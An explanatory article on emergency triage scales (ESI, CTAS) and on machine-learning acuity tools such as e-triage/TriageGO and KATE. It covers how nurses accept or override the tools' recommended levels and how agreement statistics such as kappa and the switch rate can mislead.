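# How often triage nurses accept or override machine-learning acuity recommendations, and what follows

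## Emergency triage and what counts as an override

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive at an emergency department. A nurse usually does this within minutes and records an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In some departments, machine-learning software trained on records of past visits now recommends a level, and the nurse either accepts it or overrides it by entering a different one. Whether overrides help patients depends on how well nurses triage without the software and on how the correct level is defined.

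Triage is short. Nova Scotia Health, a Canadian provincial health authority, tells patients to expect questions about what brought them in, their existing conditions and their medications, and to have their vital signs checked. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 people with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took a little over two minutes on average and never more than five.

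A patient's triage level affects how soon they get care, what type of room they get, and whether a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant treats them, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a project page from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency. But a one-level change matters more at some points on the scale than at others. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes a large hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where patients at levels 1 and 2 went straight to a room, patients at level 3 often waited hours, and patients at levels 4 and 5 went to a separate fast-track area. Moving a patient from level 3 to level 2 there can save hours of waiting, while moving one from level 5 to level 4 changes little.

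### The Emergency Severity Index

Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share at 94%. The nurse works through four decision points in order:

- **A.** Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as breathing support or emergency drugs? If so, level 1.
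- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2. Signs of a stroke qualify, and so does a fever in someone on chemotherapy.
- **C.** How many kinds of resource will the patient need before a clinician can decide on discharge, admission or transfer? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
- **D.** Are the vital signs of a patient heading for level 3, 4 or 5 outside set limits? For adults these are a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders and may move the patient up.

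The nurse counts resources by type, so a blood count and an electrolyte panel are one resource (laboratory tests), while a blood count and a chest X-ray are two. A physical examination, tablets and crutches do not count as resources. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat who needs a culture is a level 4, and a 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen who needs blood tests, fluids and a scan is a level 3. The nurse judges danger at points A and B, then forecasts at point C how much work the department will do. That forecast alone separates levels 3, 4 and 5 unless the vital signs change the level.

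### The Canadian scale

Canadian departments use the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS), which also has five levels. The nurse picks the main complaint from a standard list, then applies modifiers, which are rules based on vital signs, pain, how an injury happened, or features specific to the complaint. For example, "ripping, tearing" pain makes an otherwise non-cardiac chest pain a level 2 because it can mean a torn aorta (Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues, 2017, *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines*). They describe the levels as highly sensitive but not specific, meaning that the scale errs on the side of urgency by design. A 2025 revision is now reaching departments across the country, according to the *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report* from the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians (CAEP).

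Unlike ESI, CTAS sets target times for seeing a physician. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* lists them as immediate for level 1, then 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours for levels 2 to 5.

The CTAS rules are fixed, so software can compute a level from the nurse's entries, and "override" is already a common term in Canadian triage. Southern Health, a health region in Manitoba, tells nurses to override the computed level when the program lacks a newer rule, and to record why. One of its examples is an elderly patient with a temperature of 37.5 °C, which a nurse may rightly treat as a fever but the program will not flag.

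### Why departments wanted another method

The most common complaint about ESI is that it assigns too many patients to the middle level. According to ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, 50 to 70 percent of all emergency patients are placed at level 3. Their level doesn't help staff choose which of them to see first, and some of them are seriously ill.

Nurses also disagree with one another. Hinson and colleagues cite studies in which agreement between two people rating the same patient ranged from 0.46 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Scott Levin, the paper's senior author, also led the development of e-triage, a machine-learning alternative to ESI. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns ESI, acknowledges that studies of its use show 59% accuracy, and about 43% at decision point B. It attributes this more to training than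 to the scale. The 43% figure comes from a paper that proposes machine learning as the remedy, and the handbook lists one of that paper's authors, Deena Brecher, as an employee of Mednition, which sells triage software.

A simpler argument for software applies even if nurses are good at triage. The hospital's electronic record holds the patient's past admissions, illnesses and prescriptions, and AHRQ points out that a triage nurse does not always have time to read it.

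### How often nurses mis-triaged patients under ESI

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warranted, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. The largest measurement of both comes from Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. They took 5,315,176 adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California between 2016 and 2020 and compared each nurse's level with what happened to the patient afterwards. Five physicians and three nurses wrote the rules for the comparison:

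| Level the nurse gave | Share of visits | Under-triage if the patient went on to have | Over-triage if the patient went on to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | (not possible) | fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical intervention |
| 2 | 17.5% | a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | 61.4% | any critical intervention, early or late | fewer than two kinds of resource |
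| 4 | 19.7% | more than one kind of resource, any listed intervention, or admission | no resources |
| 5 | 0.8% | any resource, any listed intervention, or admission | (not possible) |

(The paper prints 18.1% for level 2, but its own count of 929,555 visits works out at 17.5%.)

By these rules, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, rating 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. But they assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention. The other third were assigned levels 3 to 5, including stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs (level 4) and patients in septic shock who needed a ventilator (level 3). Such patients are rare, so missing a third of them adds little to an error rate calculated over all visits.

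The over-triage figure needs the opposite correction. Sax and colleagues define "meaningful over-triage" as cases in which a patient at level 2 or 3 needed no resources at all. These made up about a quarter of over-triaged visits, or 7% of all visits. The rest were milder, such as a level 3 patient who used one kind of resource instead of two.

The under-triage rate also varied threefold across departments, and the over-triage rate varied two-and-a-half-fold. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients.

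These numbers are for adults triaged with version 4 of ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023. Triage may be less accurate for children. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage* reports on a similar study of more than a million children's visits in northern California, where nurses over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%. The rules in both studies also set a standard no one could meet, because they assume the nurse knew exactly what the patient would turn out to need when the patient arrived.

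### Overrides, upward and downward

Once a tool is in place, each visit has a recommended level, which the tool proposes, and a final level, which the nurse records. The agreement rate is the share of visits in which the two levels match. When they differ, the nurse has made an override.

A lower number means a more urgent patient, so the direction of an override is easy to get backwards. An upward override moves the patient to a more urgent level, such as from 3 to 2, and a downward override moves the patient to a less urgent one, such as from 3 to 4. Shared Health's *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023), a pocket guide from Manitoba, avoids the ambiguity by instructing users to look for the "highest (lowest number)" level.

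An upward override is not necessarily over-triage, as a case in the Emergency Nurses Association's handbook shows. A 28-year-old woman arrives with general abdominal pain, and her last period was eight weeks ago. On that history alone, she is a level 3. The nurse then finds a pulse of 120, 22 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 92/50. The handbook moves her to level 2 because she could be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one implanted outside the womb).

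Suppose a tool recommended level 3 for this woman and the nurse entered 2, which is an upward override. If she is bleeding, the override is correct, and accepting the tool's 3 would have been under-triage. But suppose her pulse, breathing and blood pressure return to normal when the nurse checks again, and the pain has a harmless cause. The handbook recommends moving a patient up if the vital signs stay out of range, and hers did not, so level 3 was enough and the same override is over-triage. An override is a difference from the tool's level, while over-triage is a difference from the level the patient needed, so neither can be inferred from the other. A nurse can also override upward and still under-triage, by moving a patient who needed level 2 from 4 to 3.

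### Four ways to judge a level

All of this assumes that someone can determine what the patient needed. Researchers have used four main standards to do so, and these would not all lead to the same conclusion about the 28-year-old.

Most studies have relied on expert review, in which clinicians read the chart or a written case and decide what the level should have been. Hinson and colleagues made a similar comparison on a large scale, because physicians at the Porto Alegre hospital routinely entered their own ESI level at the end of each visit. After grouping the levels into high, middle and low, they found that nurse and physician differed in 16,426 of 96,071 visits, or 17%. But those physicians knew the test results and how the visit had ended, so a nurse could make a sensible decision with the information available at triage and still be counted as wrong.

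Counting the resources a patient used is more objective, and it suits ESI because resources define its lower levels. But the method is partly circular, since Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that the triage level itself influences what physicians order and whom they admit. A patient whom the nurse over-triages may therefore get extra tests, which then make the level look correct. Sax and colleagues, whose rules rely heavily on resource counts, acknowledge that emergency physicians can differ twofold in how many resources they use.

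The Kaiser study's rules for critical interventions can count the handbook's model answer as an error. Under those rules, anyone who has a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival should have been a level 1, so if surgeons took the 28-year-old to the operating room that early, level 2 would be under-triage. Nurses placed 13,278 patients who had an intervention of this kind at level 2, about 7.5% of all the under-triage in the study.

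Hospital admission is a popular measure largely because it is easy to extract from records, but the handbook warns that "disposition does not equal initial acuity". Someone with a severe allergic reaction can be a true level 1, get an epinephrine injection and go home the same day. Conversely, Bullard and colleagues report that hospitals admit up to 10% of CTAS level 4 patients, who are stable by definition.

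The remaining standard, intensive care or death, is the hardest to dispute. The e-triage researchers at Johns Hopkins use a version they call a critical care outcome, meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care. These outcomes are rare. In Porto Alegre, 1.3% of patients died in hospital and 0.2% went to intensive care, so the standard is almost no help in judging whether a nurse was right to choose 3 over 4, where a large share of the decisions fall. It can also make triage look far too cautious. When the *SINEH* study judged ESI by admission to a critical care unit, over-triage was 65.5% and under-triage was 1.3%. Its 145 patients all had heart or lung symptoms, so the standard alone does not explain the difference from Kaiser's 28.9% and 3.3%. Still, a standard that assumes everyone who stayed out of critical care could have waited will wrongly include patients who stayed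 out because someone saw them quickly.

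## How the tools produce a recommended level and show it to the nurse

At Johns Hopkins, the critical care outcome is also one of three events that e-triage predicts for each arriving patient. The software turns those predictions into the recommended level.

The tool grew out of a research project that AHRQ supported with $300,000 between 2015 and 2018. The team first called it HopScore and renamed it e-triage when they built it into the hospital's electronic record, according to AHRQ's *HopScore* page. Levin and Eric Hamrock, a hospital administrator, founded a company called Stocastic based on the tool. By late 2022, the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter had bought the company and the tool, now named TriageGO. Three Johns Hopkins emergency departments were using it by then, as were hospitals in Florida and Connecticut, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with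 Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022).

### How e-triage arrives at a level

Nurses collect no extra information for the tool. They enter the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature and systolic blood pressure), and the software adds any active medical problems from the electronic record. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), the newest description of the tool, lists no other inputs. The paper's corresponding author, Levin, now works for Danaher, Beckman Coulter's parent company.

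The list doesn't include how the patient looks or how much pain they are in, although severe pain or distress can make someone a level 2 under ESI. Sophia Henry, the triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins Hospital, said in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017) that this is why nurses need to be able to change the level. A patient might be "a rock-solid 4" to the computer, she said, while the nurse can see that the patient is sicker.

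The inputs go into a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 65 or has a pulse above 110. The chain ends at a group of past patients who gave the same answers, and the share of that group who had the outcome is the tree's estimate for the new patient. Each tree comes from a different random sample of past visits, so the trees make different mistakes, and averaging their estimates cancels some of the mistakes out. (*What if AI ran ER triage?*, discussed below, correctly tells readers that the tool is not a language model, but wrongly adds that random forests rely on neural networks.)

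The tool estimates three risks in this way. One is the risk of the critical care outcome. Beckman Coulter's 2023 white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients*, defines the other two events:

- **Emergency procedure:** surgery in an operating room, including cardiac catheterization, within 12 hours of the decision to admit, transfer or discharge.
- **Hospitalization:** admission to any inpatient unit, or direct transfer to another acute care hospital.

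The tool then uses cut-offs to convert the three risks into one level. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the patient's risk of critical care or an emergency procedure is high enough. For all other patients, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of hospitalization.

An ACEP Now article by Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, a Johns Hopkins emergency physician, describes two patients with chest pain and similar vital signs. One is 20 and healthy, and the other is 70 with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes. Both would be level 3 under ESI. Every risk and cut-off below is invented for illustration.

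| Recommended level | Invented rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Risk of critical care or of an emergency procedure is at least 20% |
| 2 | Either of those risks is at least 5% |
| 3 | Both are below 5%, and risk of hospitalization is at least 25% |
| 4 | Both are below 5%, and risk of hospitalization is 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Both are below 5%, and risk of hospitalization is below 5% |

Suppose the forest has only three trees, and their estimates of the 70-year-old's risk of critical care are 3%, 8% and 7%. The average is 6%. If the risk of an emergency procedure is 2% and the risk of hospitalization is 45%, the recommended level is 2, because the 6% risk of critical care is above the 5% cut-off. The 20-year-old's risks of the same three outcomes might be 0.2%, 0.1% and 6%, so the recommended level would be 4.

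Raising the cut-off for level 2 from 5% to 7% would move the 70-year-old to level 3, even though the patient and the forecast are the same.

Beckman Coulter removed the real cut-offs from its white paper "for proprietary reasons", but the paper includes a chart of one department's "targeted acuity distribution", the share of patients it should have at each level. Hinson and Levin also recommend matching the levels to each department's capacity and needs. A recommended level therefore combines a forecast, whose calibration can be checked against later events, with a choice about how many patients a department wants at each level. A nurse who changes a 3 to a 2 could agree with the forecast entirely but disagree with the cut-off.

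The forecasts are also specific to each hospital, because the developers train the model on that hospital's own past visits. In the 2017 article, Levin said that people who come by ambulance to Howard County General Hospital in suburban Maryland are usually quite sick compared with its other patients, while some people come by ambulance to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore because they need a meal. The same patient could therefore get different recommended levels at the two hospitals, and an agreement rate measured at one applies to a slightly different version of the tool than the other uses.

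### The 2018 study behind e-triage

Levin, Toerper and colleagues (2018) made the first published case for the tool in *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes*. They ran the model on records of 172,726 past adult visits to urban and community emergency departments and compared its levels with the ESI levels nurses had assigned.

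They first measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

The comparison with nurses needed more care. A tool can catch more sick patients simply by calling more people urgent, so the researchers matched e-triage's distribution of levels to the nurses'. Even so, e-triage would have moved 14,326 patients up from level 3, more than a tenth of everyone at that level. These patients did turn out to be sicker:

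| | Patients e-triage would have moved up | ESI level 3 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care or emergency procedure | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Hospitalization | 45.4% | 18.9% |

This is good evidence that level 3 contains a higher-risk group and that software can find much of it from information available at triage. It is weaker evidence that all 14,326 patients were assigned the wrong level, since only about 890 of them, or 1 in 16, needed critical care or an emergency procedure. That risk may well justify seeing someone sooner, but this is again a decision about cut-offs. The levels also had to stay the same size, so roughly as many patients had to leave levels 1 and 2 as entered them. The gain therefore depends on how safely the patients who were moved out could have waited.

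No nurse in this study saw a recommendation, so none could override one. Levin and colleagues called for a prospective test. They also disclosed that Levin and Hamrock had cofounded the start-up formed to commercialize the tool, and that Johns Hopkins University was an equity partner in the company and had applied for a patent.

### KATE, which imitates expert use of ESI

Mednition's tool, KATE, is instead trained to predict the ESI level itself. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes how its developers built it from 147,052 usable visits to two US hospitals.

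KATE uses much more information than e-triage, including pain scores, level of consciousness, medications, and the nurse's typed notes. The software extracts medical terms from the notes and treats "chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as separate items. Like e-triage, KATE consists of decision trees, but a method called XGBoost builds them in sequence, with each new tree built mainly to correct the errors of earlier ones.

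The ESI levels used for training come from nurses, who sometimes make mistakes. To address this, the developers had a nurse and two emergency physicians review 19,652 records in which KATE's prediction differed from the triage nurse's level. The reviewers kept the triage nurse's level in 41% of these records and changed it in the other 59%, though not necessarily to KATE's level, since they could choose one that neither had given. The remaining records, well over 100,000, went into training with the triage nurse's original level.

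For the final test, the clinical team agreed on a correct level for 729 randomly chosen records that KATE had not trained on:

| Correct level, according to the clinicians | Records | KATE correct | Nurse correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 145 | 80.0% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 277 | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 210 | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 92 | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| All | 729 | 75.9% | 59.8% |

The difference at level 2 matters most, since nurses gave 57.9% of those patients a less urgent level than the clinicians did. But the test favors KATE in at least two ways. The team that set the correct levels had also corrected the training records, so KATE was trained on the same team's judgments. The team also had only the written record, while the nurses had met the patients. If a nurse chose a more urgent level because a patient looked grey and sweaty but didn't write that down, the test would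 count the nurse's choice as an error.

The standard was also somewhat unreliable. Working alone, the three clinicians matched their agreed answers only 75.3% of the time on average, and the researchers dropped 71 other records because they had too little documentation or the clinicians could not agree. Mednition paid for the study, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors.

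### What a nurse agrees with

A nurse who accepts a level from e-triage agrees that the patient's risk falls within the band the department has assigned to that level, while a nurse who accepts a level from KATE agrees that an expert following the ESI handbook would have chosen it. The two levels can differ even when nobody is mistaken about the patient.

If the 20-year-old with chest pain will need blood tests and an X-ray, that counts as two kinds of resource, so the patient is level 3 under ESI but level 4 under the hypothetical cut-offs above. A nurse who changes e-triage's level 4 to level 3 makes an upward override and applies ESI correctly.

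Johns Hopkins dealt with this by asking nurses to change how they judge acuity. In Beckman Coulter's white paper, Henry says that nurses there now "only think about the likelihood of admission" rather than the work a patient will require. But it isn't clear that everyone using the tool has made this change. During the AHRQ-funded project, nurses also assigned an ESI level. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) describes three departments in the northeastern US that adopted the tool, where the recommendation appears as an ESI score and nurses assign their own score as they normally would. In such departments, some overrides may occur because the tool's level is based on risk and the nurse's is based on resources.

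Developers disagree about which target is better. Ivanov and colleagues object that some emergencies, such as very low blood sugar, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and opioid overdose, rarely lead to intensive care or surgery. Many of these patients recover within hours of treatment, so a model trained on outcomes learns mostly from cases with good outcomes and may recommend too low a level for future patients with these conditions.

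Hinson and Levin argue that ESI would leave too many patients at the middle level even if nurses applied it perfectly. They cite a supplement to the Kaiser study by Sax and colleagues, in which 59.7% of patients belonged at level 3 by objective ESI criteria, so a tool that imitated ESI perfectly would put all of them there.

Both objections are sound, and they suggest different patterns of overrides. With e-triage, nurses will probably need to move patients to a more urgent level when the danger is immediate but brief. They should need to do this less often with KATE, but accepting all of its recommendations won't do much to distinguish among the many patients at level 3.

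Canada's software follows rules and makes no forecast. *Consistency of CTAS scores by presenting complaint pre and post eCTAS implementation*, by McLeod, Thompson and colleagues, describes how Ontario's version, eCTAS, applies the CTAS rules to the nurse's entries. A nurse who accepts its level is agreeing that the rules fit this patient. The nurse can also influence the level before it appears, without an override, by choosing a different complaint or adding a modifier.

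### What appears on the screen, and when

E-triage recommends a level before the nurse chooses one. In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Hinson tells Dorothy Brooks that when the nurse enters the patient's details and moves to the next screen, the software calculates the risks and sends a level back to the electronic record. The level appears in the section where nurses record acuity, next to a short explanation.

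The explanation comes from a technique called Shapley Additive Explanations, which divides a prediction into the contributions of each input. For the invented 70-year-old, it might attribute two percentage points of the 6% risk to age and one to diabetes. The software then puts these results into plain language, which is probably the right format. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that clinicians consider technical charts a burden and prefer written summaries that follow clinical guidelines. From e-triage's explanation, a nurse can learn that age and diabetes raised the predicted risk, but not why a 6% risk should mean level 2.

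In the three northeastern departments, the screen asked whether the nurse agreed or disagreed with the recommendation, and the nurse also assigned a level. A nurse who disagrees can enter a reason, which the developers use to revise the tool. The 2017 account from Johns Hopkins suggests that this is a routine part of every override, while the later white paper says only that nurses "can" do it. Either way, disagreeing may take a little more work than agreeing.

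KATE instead responds about eight seconds after the nurse finishes the assessment and assigns a level, while the patient is still there, according to Credenza Health's *Should Your Facility Use KATE AI?*. If its level differs from the nurse's, the nurse can ask more questions and reconsider. The software may also notify the charge nurse, who supervises the shift.

This second look can bring up something the patient never mentioned. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, who directs emergency nursing at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, gives the example of a patient with a fever who doesn't mention having sickle cell disease. KATE can find the diagnosis in the record and suggest a more urgent level. Shanahan also recalls a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how sick a patient was. The patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The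 story helped win over the staff, but it is one case, picked because the software was right.

The order of display matters when a nurse is busy or unsure, because a nurse who ignores KATE's message keeps their own level, while the easiest response to e-triage is to accept the level already on the screen. With KATE, the nurse chooses a level before seeing the recommendation, so a hospital that saves that first level can measure independent agreement at every visit. When a nurse accepts e-triage's level, the entry doesn't show whether the nurse would have chosen it anyway.

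### The one-level limit

Most hospitals that use e-triage let nurses accept the recommended level or move one number up or down, "but not further away", Hinson tells Brooks. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a less restrictive arrangement, in which nurses keep their autonomy and may assign levels that differ from the recommendation. Hinson's remark appears to be the only public account of the limit, and it doesn't cover which hospitals apply it or whether nurses can get around it in an emergency.

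A limit like this protects against typing errors and wild guesses, but it also stops nurses from fully correcting the tool's largest mistakes. Suppose a patient in anaphylaxis needs level 1, and e-triage recommends level 3 because most people with allergic reactions go home. Under the limit, the most urgent level the nurse can enter is 2. The nurse would presumably call for help without waiting for the computer, and physicians can change the level later. But the nurse's recorded level would still be under-triage, and the record would show that the nurse disagreed with the tool by only one level.

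If a study finds that all overrides at these hospitals are one level in size, the reason could be that nurses and software rarely differ by more, or it could be the limit.

### Language models

No published study cited here had a language model recommend levels to nurses during live triage. A hospital could be using one without having published anything, but researchers so far have mainly tested these models away from the triage desk. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built a system in Hong Kong that looks up triage guidelines and similar past cases before suggesting a level, and evaluated it retrospectively.

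Another comparison, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, scored nurses and two chatbots against physicians' ESI levels for about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians in 76.1% of cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. Both models are well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. A review by Hong and colleagues, which runs to April 2026, found that generative models are fast but tend to over-triage.

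*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes the closest thing to live use, a pilot in which staff used a language model in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The researchers judged it safe, but clinicians used it less and less over the four-week trial. The paper's summary doesn't mention triage nurses or acuity levels.

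## How agreement is calculated and what a high rate can hide

In *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients*, Beckman Coulter advises hospitals that adopt its tool to collect agreement rates and show nursing leaders that the rates are improving. This advice assumes that a higher rate is better. But the rate also rises when nurses stop questioning the recommendations, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the tool is usually right.

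The calculation starts with a table that pairs each recommended level with the nurse's final level. The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 visits, with matches in bold.

| Recommended level | Final 1 | Final 2 | Final 3 | Final 4 | Final 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | **205** | 29 | 1 | 0 | 240 |
| 3 | 1 | 45 | **335** | 19 | 0 | 400 |
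| 4 | 0 | 4 | 30 | **256** | 10 | 300 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | **46** | 50 |
| Total | 14 | 256 | 395 | 279 | 56 | 1,000 |

The bold cells add up to 850, so the agreement rate is 85%. Nurses overrode the recommendation in the other 150 visits, 89 times upward (left of the bold cell in each row) and 61 times downward (right of it). Only seven of the 150 overrides moved a patient by more than one level.

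Level 1 has almost no effect on the overall rate. If nurses had changed all ten of the tool's level 1 recommendations, agreement would have fallen only from 85% to 84.2%. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a remedy called specific agreement, which divides the matches in one category by the average number of times the two raters used it. The tool recommended level 1 ten times and the nurses assigned it 14 times, for an average of 12. They matched on eight patients, so specific agreement is 67% at level 1, compared with 88% at level 4.

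### Allowing for chance

Two people who sorted patients at random would still match sometimes, and they would match more often if most patients belonged at one level. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, across the five levels, of the tool's share of patients at each level multiplied by the nurses' share at the same level. For the table above, this is 0.010 × 0.014 + 0.240 × 0.256 + 0.400 × 0.395 + 0.300 × 0.279 + 0.050 × 0.056, or about 0.306. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.306) / (1 − 0.306), or 0.78.

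Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when agreement is worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. In this example, nurses and the tool disagreed in 15% of visits, compared with the 69% expected by chance. The observed disagreement was therefore about 22% of the disagreement expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.22, or 0.78.

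The correction matters when comparing hospitals. Suppose two departments group the levels into high acuity (1 and 2), middle (3) and low (4 and 5), and both report 85% agreement. Within each department, the nurses put the same share of patients in each band as the tool does.

| | High | Middle | Low | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 25% | 40% | 35% | 34.5% | 0.77 |
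| Department B | 15% | 70% | 15% | 53.5% | 0.68 |

Department A resembles the three departments in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* after they adopted the tool, when nurses put 39.7% of patients at level 3 and 35.4% at levels 4 and 5. Department B has about the same share of patients at level 3 as Johns Hopkins Hospital had before the tool, which was 65 to 70%. A nurse who entered level 3 for every patient would agree with the tool 70% of the time in department B, with a kappa of zero, but only 40% of the time in department A.

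Kappa can be low even when raters almost always match, if one category is very common. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots this effect for two equally accurate raters, and it is clear once a category holds more than 60% of cases, as department B's middle band does. Some statisticians therefore reject kappa's way of estimating chance agreement, an objection that *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* attributes to Gwet. Nurses don't choose levels at random, so chance agreement is only a benchmark. Department B's lower kappa doesn't prove that its nurses and tool assess patients less alike, but it does make the 85% agreement there weaker evidence that they assess patients alike.

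### Partial credit for near misses

Plain kappa treats a change from 3 to 2 and a change from 5 to 1 as equally serious. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size, then compares the total with the total expected by chance. A two-level difference counts twice as much as a one-level difference with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

The invented table has 143 one-level overrides and seven two-level overrides. With linear weights, the penalties total 157, compared with about 960 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 157/960, or 0.84. With quadratic weights, the penalties total 171, compared with about 1,565 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.89. The same 1,000 visits can produce a kappa of 0.78, 0.84 or 0.89, depending on the weighting.

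Actual triage data show similar gaps. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* uses color codes to compare that tool with routine prehospital triage. For patients in Thailand, kappa was 0.70 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights. The researchers prefer quadratic weights because mistaking a red patient for green is more dangerous than mistaking one for yellow.

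Weighting disagreements by size is reasonable, but it makes one-level disagreements look minor, and these may be nearly all the disagreements in triage. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, argues that weighted kappa overstates the reliability of triage scales for this reason. Both kinds of weights give a change from 3 to 2 the same small penalty as a change from 5 to 4, although the first can matter far more to the patient. Most published triage studies report weighted kappa, according to *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, so kappas from different studies may not be comparable.

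### Whether the nurse saw the recommendation first

None of these statistics measures how the nurse arrived at the final level. Independent agreement, where nurses choose a level without seeing the tool's, measures how similarly nurses and the tool assess patients. Once a nurse has seen the recommendation, agreement also reflects its influence.

A study at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh, *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, shows how to measure independent agreement. An emergency physician triaged each patient as usual, and a research assistant then entered the patient's details into ChatGPT and recorded its answer, so the physician couldn't have copied the software. When the two answers differed, a consultant who had seen neither reviewed the case. Because the consultant reviewed only disagreements, any mistake that the physician and ChatGPT both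 made would have gone unnoticed.

It isn't always clear which kind of agreement a published figure describes. AHRQ reports 80% concordance between e-triage and the ESI levels nurses assigned during the Johns Hopkins project, but doesn't say whether the nurses chose those levels before or after seeing the recommendation.

To find out how often advice changes a nurse's mind, a hospital has to record the nurse's first judgment, then show the recommendation, then record the final level. The switch rate is the number of visits in which the nurse changed to the tool's level, divided by the number in which the nurse's first level differed from it. Suppose two departments each have 1,000 visits and 85% final agreement, and no nurse moves away from a level that already matched:

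| | First level matched | First level differed | Nurse switched to the tool's level | Switch rate | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department C | 800 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 85% |
| Department D | 500 | 500 | 350 | 70% | 85% |

The tool changed seven times as many decisions in department D. A hospital that saved only the final acuity levels would see no difference between the two departments.

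In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind among doctors. They analyzed four experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. The cases came from past patients, so the diagnoses didn't affect anyone's care.

| Task | Final agreement with the AI | Advice that changed the clinician's answer to match the AI's |
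|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 10% |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 19% |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% |

Final agreement was almost the same for X-rays and MRI scans, but the advice changed answers about six times as often for X-rays. The last column is a share of all advice, so it isn't the switch rate. Because both tasks had yes-or-no answers, the switch rate can be estimated from the paper's other figures, at about 45% for X-rays and 10% for MRI scans. The X-ray experiment had only seven orthopedists and 12 images, so its figures are rough, but the comparison is still a good reason not to treat agreement as a measure of influence.

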